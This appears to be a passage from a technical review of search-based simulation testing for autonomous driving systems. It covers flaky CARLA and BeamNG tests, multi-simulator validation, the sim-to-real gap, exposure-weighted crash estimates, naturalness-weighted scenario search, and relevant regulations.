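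Giving search methods equal budgets is harder than it looks. AdvSim's genetic algorithm had 21 times as many trials as the best competing method, though readers can see this in the results. Simulations used for tuning are easier to overlook. A genetic algorithm needs a population size and rates of mutation and crossover, and researchers often choose these in trial runs on the same system that they later test. Random search needs no such runs. If tuning takes 1,000 simulations and the search takes 2,000, random search should get 3,000, unless the team will reuse the settings in enough searches to make the tuning runs a small share of each.

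Repeats matter more for the genetic algorithm because a lucky early find affects the scenarios it breeds afterwards. On the second emergency brake, its ten sets contained between 109 and 661 failures each, although each set already combined six runs. With that much variation, chance could strongly affect a single comparison, such as the one between AV-Fuzzer and other methods. Reporting each run's result also lets readers see whether one method performs better consistently or only on average.

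The baselines should include both random search and a method that deliberately spreads out its tests. On the second brake, combinatorial testing found more crash types than the genetic algorithm with about the same number of tests, and it didn't require designing a score. A shared benchmark makes such comparisons easier. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) ran test generators on the same lane-keeping systems, on flat two-lane roads in sunshine, and compared how much of a map of test features each covered.

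Coverage of the failure region can be measured only where there is enough compute to test a full grid of inputs. Sorokin and colleagues suggest screening new algorithms on mathematical test functions with a known failure region, or using surrogate models in place of the simulator. An algorithm that clusters its failures on a three-input problem that takes little compute is unlikely to spread them evenly over Apollo's scenarios, but good coverage on the smaller problem would not guarantee good coverage in Apollo.

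## Simulator noise, realism and what a simulated crash says about real roads

In many simulators, a test's score or verdict can change when someone reruns the same scenario with the same software. Such *flaky tests* make it harder to compare search methods by their scores, because the comparison assumes that each scenario has one score. Many of the failures that Ebadi and colleagues found on Apollo did not recur. An engineer can't easily debug a crash that happens only in some runs, and may reasonably doubt that it would happen on a road.

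### The same scenario, run ten times

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common flaky tests are. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran each test ten times. They fixed the random seeds where the simulator allowed it and ran the simulators in step with the driving system, so the remaining variation was unintended.

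| Driving system and simulator | Score varied notably | Verdict changed | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic manager, CARLA | 4–65% | 4–16% | 1.5 |
| Pylot, CARLA | 4–23% | 0–6% | 5.6 |
| TransFuser, CARLA | 4–98% | 0–40% | 12 |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG | 46–68% | 23–74% | 2 |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG, empty road | 13% | 1% | 1 |

The ranges cover four measures: lane keeping, distance to other vehicles, distance to fixed objects and distance to the destination. The last set-up used only lane keeping. A score varied "notably" if its spread over ten runs exceeded 5% of the largest spread for that measure. The 98% is less alarming than it looks, because it comes from TransFuser's distance to the destination, which hardly differed between runs and never changed a verdict. The paper's introduction gives 68% as the highest share. The changed verdicts are more serious. In BeamNG, 74%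 of the tests passed the check on distance to other vehicles in some runs and failed it in others.

Throwing out strange-looking runs would leave most of the flaky tests in place. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests, and 28 looked like normal driving with different outcomes, such as an ego vehicle that hit another car in some runs and missed it in others. In 11 tests a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. Only one test broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished from under the car.

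In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) found a similar problem with the end-to-end system TF++. They cut a standard set of CARLA routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. The number of violations changed between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). At one four-way stop, depending on the run, the ego vehicle got through safely, got stuck facing a red car, hit that car, or hit both the car and a motorcyclist.

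The 31% overstates how often the verdict changed, because a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others also counts as flaky. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, and only CARLA's collision count varied, from zero to five. Osikowicz and colleagues also used an old version of CARLA (0.9.10.1), and CARLA's developers say later releases are more repeatable. But repeated runs can still differ. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five CARLA runs of one scenario with the same seed produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. Those runs diverged only after a collision, so the difference would not have affected a search for the first collision.

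This kind of noise is avoidable in principle. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, and each scenario played out identically every time. They suspect that CARLA's variation comes from parallel tasks, arithmetic rounding, and a game engine designed more for fast graphics than for exact repetition.

### How a search collects lucky scores

A genetic algorithm favours the most extreme scores, so it also favours the most extreme errors. Suppose scenario A always leaves a smallest gap of 2 m between the ego vehicle and another car. Ten other scenarios leave 3 m in nine runs out of ten and 0.5 m in the tenth. If the search simulates each scenario once, the chance that at least one of the ten beats A is

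1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The search then ranks that scenario as the most dangerous. If it stores scores instead of simulating survivors again, as is common, the lucky 0.5 m result can keep the scenario in the population for many generations, even though its offspring inherit only the manoeuvres and not the chance effect that produced the score.

Averaging three runs per scenario cuts the 65% to about 25%, because one of the ten would need at least two lucky runs out of three. It also triples the simulation time. AV-Fuzzer's ten hours allowed about 167 simulations, enough for only 55 scenarios at three runs each.

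Averaging repeated runs can hide a real hazard, though. If a crash happens once in ten runs because two cars arrive a fraction of a second earlier, the same could happen in real traffic, where timing also varies. Amini and colleagues therefore kept the worst result from ten runs of each test. With Pylot, 66 of 1,000 random tests had at least one run in which the car came too close to another vehicle, whereas single runs found 19 such failures. The researchers present this as a large gain, but the reruns took ten times as many simulations. At the single-run rate, 10,000 different tests would have found about 190 failures, so repeating tests is a poor way to discover failures, although it works well for checking them.

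(For CARLA's traffic manager, the paper gives 645 failures with reruns and none without on the same measure. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that only 66 of 1,000 tests ever changed verdict.)

At 5.6 minutes per run, 10,000 Pylot simulations take 39 days. Amini and colleagues reduced this by training a classifier to predict from the first run whether a test is flaky, and repeating only the tests predicted to be flaky. For Pylot, this method took 3,631 simulations, and the worst scores it found lay between those from single runs and those from ten. A search could also rerun only the few scenarios it returns. Even ten runs leave some doubt, since a crash that fails to occur one time in ten will still occur in all ten runs 35% of the time.

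Osikowicz and colleagues recommend measuring the noise before an experiment by running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, this takes at least 25 hours, which is modest compared with the time needed for most of the searches it would help to interpret.

### Failures that two simulators share

Even a crash that happens on every run can be a product of one simulator's physics. In their work on simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues describe a 70-metre road with three bends where the same lane-keeping software stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

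Sorokin and colleagues' tool, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It looks for roads that differ from earlier tests and make the car stray far from the centre line in both simulators, with similar results in each. A run fails if the car strays by more than 2.2 m. The three roads below are invented examples.

| Road | Deviation in BeamNG | Deviation in Donkey | Difference |
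|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Q | 2.5 m | 2.4 m | 0.1 m |
| R | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0 m |

A search in BeamNG alone would rank P highest, but P may only reveal a quirk of BeamNG. MultiSim reports only Q, because Q fails in both simulators. All three roads are still on the Pareto front, since P has the largest deviation in BeamNG and R has the smallest difference between simulators. Rewarding agreement therefore also keeps harmless roads like R, where simulators easily produce similar results, and some of the search is used on them.

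The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks and checked a sample of the failures in a third simulator. A failure counted as valid only if the car left its lane there in all five runs. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator, whose failures had to recur in both other simulators. Part of this gap arises because MultiSim had already dropped every road that failed in only one of its two simulators, while the single-simulator searches had no such filter.

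The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and the results are mixed. For DAVE-2, a network that steers from camera images, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as searching with the best pair of simulators. For TCP, a network that also uses the planned path, searches with two of the three pairs found more than the single-simulator searches.

The choice of simulator pair also matters a lot. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for the DAVE-2 driving system but only 25% for TCP. A team would have to recheck a pair for each new driving system, which requires the third simulator that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

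Comparing simulators can still miss real failures. All three simulators showed the same sunny asphalt road on green grass, so none could expose a failure caused by rain. If only one simulator models skidding well, the simulators will disagree about a real skid, and the search will discard it. The roads also had no other traffic. For a cut-in, the simulators would have to reproduce the same manoeuvre by the NPC vehicle before the ego vehicle's responses could be compared.

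### From the simulator to a physical car

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulator error. A simulator gives *false confidence* when it hides failures that would occur on the road. *False alarms* are failures that occur only in the simulator, and engineers waste time on them. Evolutionary search is especially prone to false alarms because it will exploit any simulator quirk that raises its score.

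In a review of 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality, only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. If a study only makes camera images more lifelike, for example, a tester can't learn from it whether a failed test would now pass.

One way to avoid risking a real car is to use a *digital twin*, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) searched for difficult roads separately in Udacity and BeamNG, ran each simulator's roads in the other, and combined the results. The combination predicted lane-keeping failures in a digital twin of a 1:16 scale car better than either simulator alone. Sorokin and colleagues later found that 65% of this method's failures were valid, close to MultiSim's 70%. But a digital twin is itself a simulator, so the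 experiment shows only that two general simulators can substitute for a more specific one.

A physical car did take part in an experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a model car with a camera and a depth sensor on small indoor tracks, and tested a modular and an end-to-end system in four ways:

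- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data
- with the real car and real sensor data, into which the program inserted virtual obstacles (*mixed reality*)
- with the real car and real obstacles

Pure simulation underestimated how much the real car's behaviour varied. Putting the real car in the loop made its movements more realistic but did not remove the differences between simulated and real sensor data. Those differences changed the driving more than differences in how the car responded to its controls. Of the three substitutes, only mixed reality reproduced the real car's failures.

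This is a problem for the many searches on Apollo that bypass perception. A crash found this way could be more likely on a road, where Apollo would have worse information. It could also disappear, because if Apollo detects a car half a second later, it may brake at a different moment. The experiment can't show which is more common, because its obstacles stood still and its tracks were a few metres across. None of these studies used a full-size vehicle to restage a crash that an evolutionary search had found in Apollo.

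### How often would it happen?

Even if a simulated crash is physically accurate, it doesn't reveal how much the flaw matters. The expected number of crashes from one kind of situation is

crashes per million km = encounters per million km × probability of a crash in each encounter

Take two situations with invented figures.

| Situation | Encounters per million km | Crash probability | Crashes per million km |
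|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in 5 m ahead and brakes hard | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |
| A slow car drifts over the lane marking | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

A search would soon fill its archive with the first situation, since nine in ten attempts end in a crash. Running the second 1,000 times might produce only one crash, yet it would cause 22 times as many crashes as the first on the road.

The share of simulations that end in a crash cannot replace these figures. The two-stage method in *From Conflicts to Collisions* produced 310 collisions in 1,600 searches on Apollo, but it deliberately steered the traffic towards conflicts, so the result does not mean that Apollo crashes in 19% of encounters. A better search would have raised the percentage without making Apollo any less safe.

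To estimate the probability of a crash, a tester has to sample scenarios at the rates they occur in traffic, or correct for any difference. Sampling at those rates is slow. If one in 10,000 cut-ins ends in a crash, a tester needs about 100,000 simulations to see ten crashes.

*Subset simulation*, which Song and colleagues include in their review of research for industry, breaks the problem into steps. The program first draws 1,000 cut-ins from a model of recorded traffic and notes how dangerous the top 10% are. It then generates 1,000 more that follow the same traffic model but are at least that dangerous, and again finds the top 10%. If a tenth of the scenarios pass each level and the fourth level is a crash, the estimate is

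0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

after about 4,000 simulations. Like a genetic algorithm, this method moves step by step towards danger, but it keeps track of how rare each step was. Its answer is still only as good as the traffic model and the simulator. It also covers only cut-ins, so the tester needs road data to find out how often cut-ins happen.

### Keeping the search close to recorded traffic

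A less ambitious goal is to make a search prefer hazards that resemble real driving. In *On-Demand Scenario Generation*, Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded traffic to estimate how likely a particular set of speeds, distances and timings is for each type of situation. They combined this naturalness score *N* with a danger score *D*, which depends on the number of collisions and the shortest time to collision. Both run from 0 to 1, and a setting *w* controls the balance:

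G = (D^(w²) + N^((1−w)²))^k, where k = e^(w(1−w))

The search looks for scenarios with a high G. The outer exponent *k* is the same for every scenario at a given setting, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Here is the sum inside the brackets for two invented scenarios.

| Scenario | D | N | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent swerve | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.90 |
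| Slow merge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

A setting of 0 ranks scenarios by naturalness alone, and a setting of 1 ranks them by danger alone. The merge ranks higher than the swerve at settings up to 0.5, but the swerve ranks higher at 0.7.

On Apollo 9.0, the share of scenarios that ended in an accident rose from 4% at the most natural setting to 21% at a setting of 0.3 and 38% at the most dangerous one. But the variety of accidents did not rise with it. Yan and colleagues sorted collisions into 18 possible types by the position of the other car and the difference in speed, and found 15 types at each end of the scale. One type appeared only at the two most natural settings, so a tester who searches only for extreme danger could miss crashes that occur in ordinary-looking traffic.

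The 4% is not a crash rate for everyday driving either, because the search at that setting targets the most typical scenarios instead of sampling the full range. It also covers only six situations, which Yan and colleagues chose because they cause the most costly accidents in the United States.

They also warn against testing only with natural traffic. On natural scenarios alone, a simple rule-based driver got a safety score of 86.2, ahead of Apollo's 84.4. With all settings included, Apollo led 85.1 to 61.7. The rule-based driver ran in a much simpler simulator than Apollo, so the comparison is rough. The combined score also depends heavily on how the settings are weighted. The middle setting counts for 79% of it and the two extremes for almost nothing.

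Another idea is to ask a language model whether a scenario is realistic. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, converted generated driving scenarios into text, made small changes such as moving a vehicle's position by 1%, and asked three models to judge their realism. Llama 4 Maverick judged 80% of the scenarios correctly, compared with 74% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 61% for GPT-5.

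Wu and colleagues assumed that every scenario was realistic, so "correctly" here means that the model classified the scenario as realistic. A model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The scenarios came from a generator with realism constraints, not from recorded traffic, so some of GPT-5's rejections may have been justified. For use in a search, it matters more whether a model rejects impossible traffic, because a genetic algorithm will quickly find and exploit whatever the model wrongly accepts. Newer models may be better judges, but this benchmark cannot establish that because it includes no scenarios labelled unrealistic.

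### What engineers and regulators ask for

Realism was also a main concern of the 21 practitioners at a car company who discussed research papers with Song and colleagues in 2026. They considered most of the search-based methods relevant and praised *On-Demand Scenario Generation* for using real traffic data. They rated EpiTESTER as highly useful. This genetic algorithm temporarily freezes the genes that matter least, which helps with the company's growing collection of scenarios. They also valued a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, because differences between software versions are clearest near that limit.

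The practitioners were less convinced by MORLOT, the reinforcement learning tool that had done no better than random testing in the replication by Giamattei and colleagues. They found its scenarios hard to interpret and thought that searching only for broken requirements could produce unrealistic traffic. AutoFuzz seemed promising, but the company could not readily use it. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers can't freely alter, and its systems don't yet support large numbers of arbitrary simulations. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods.

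Practitioners at one company gave these opinions about summaries of papers, without running the tools. Their approval shows that the methods address a need, but it does not show that the methods would find useful faults in the company's software.

Regulators ask for evidence that a search alone can't provide. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its simulator is credible. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a model of a careful human driver to separate cut-ins that the system should handle from those that nobody could avoid. A search can look for failures among the avoidable cut-ins.

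ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any part failing, comes closest to describing a role for evolutionary search. Under it, developers address known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A search can help find the unknown scenarios, but the argument about remaining risk also needs exposure data and a simulator whose results also occur with a physical car.
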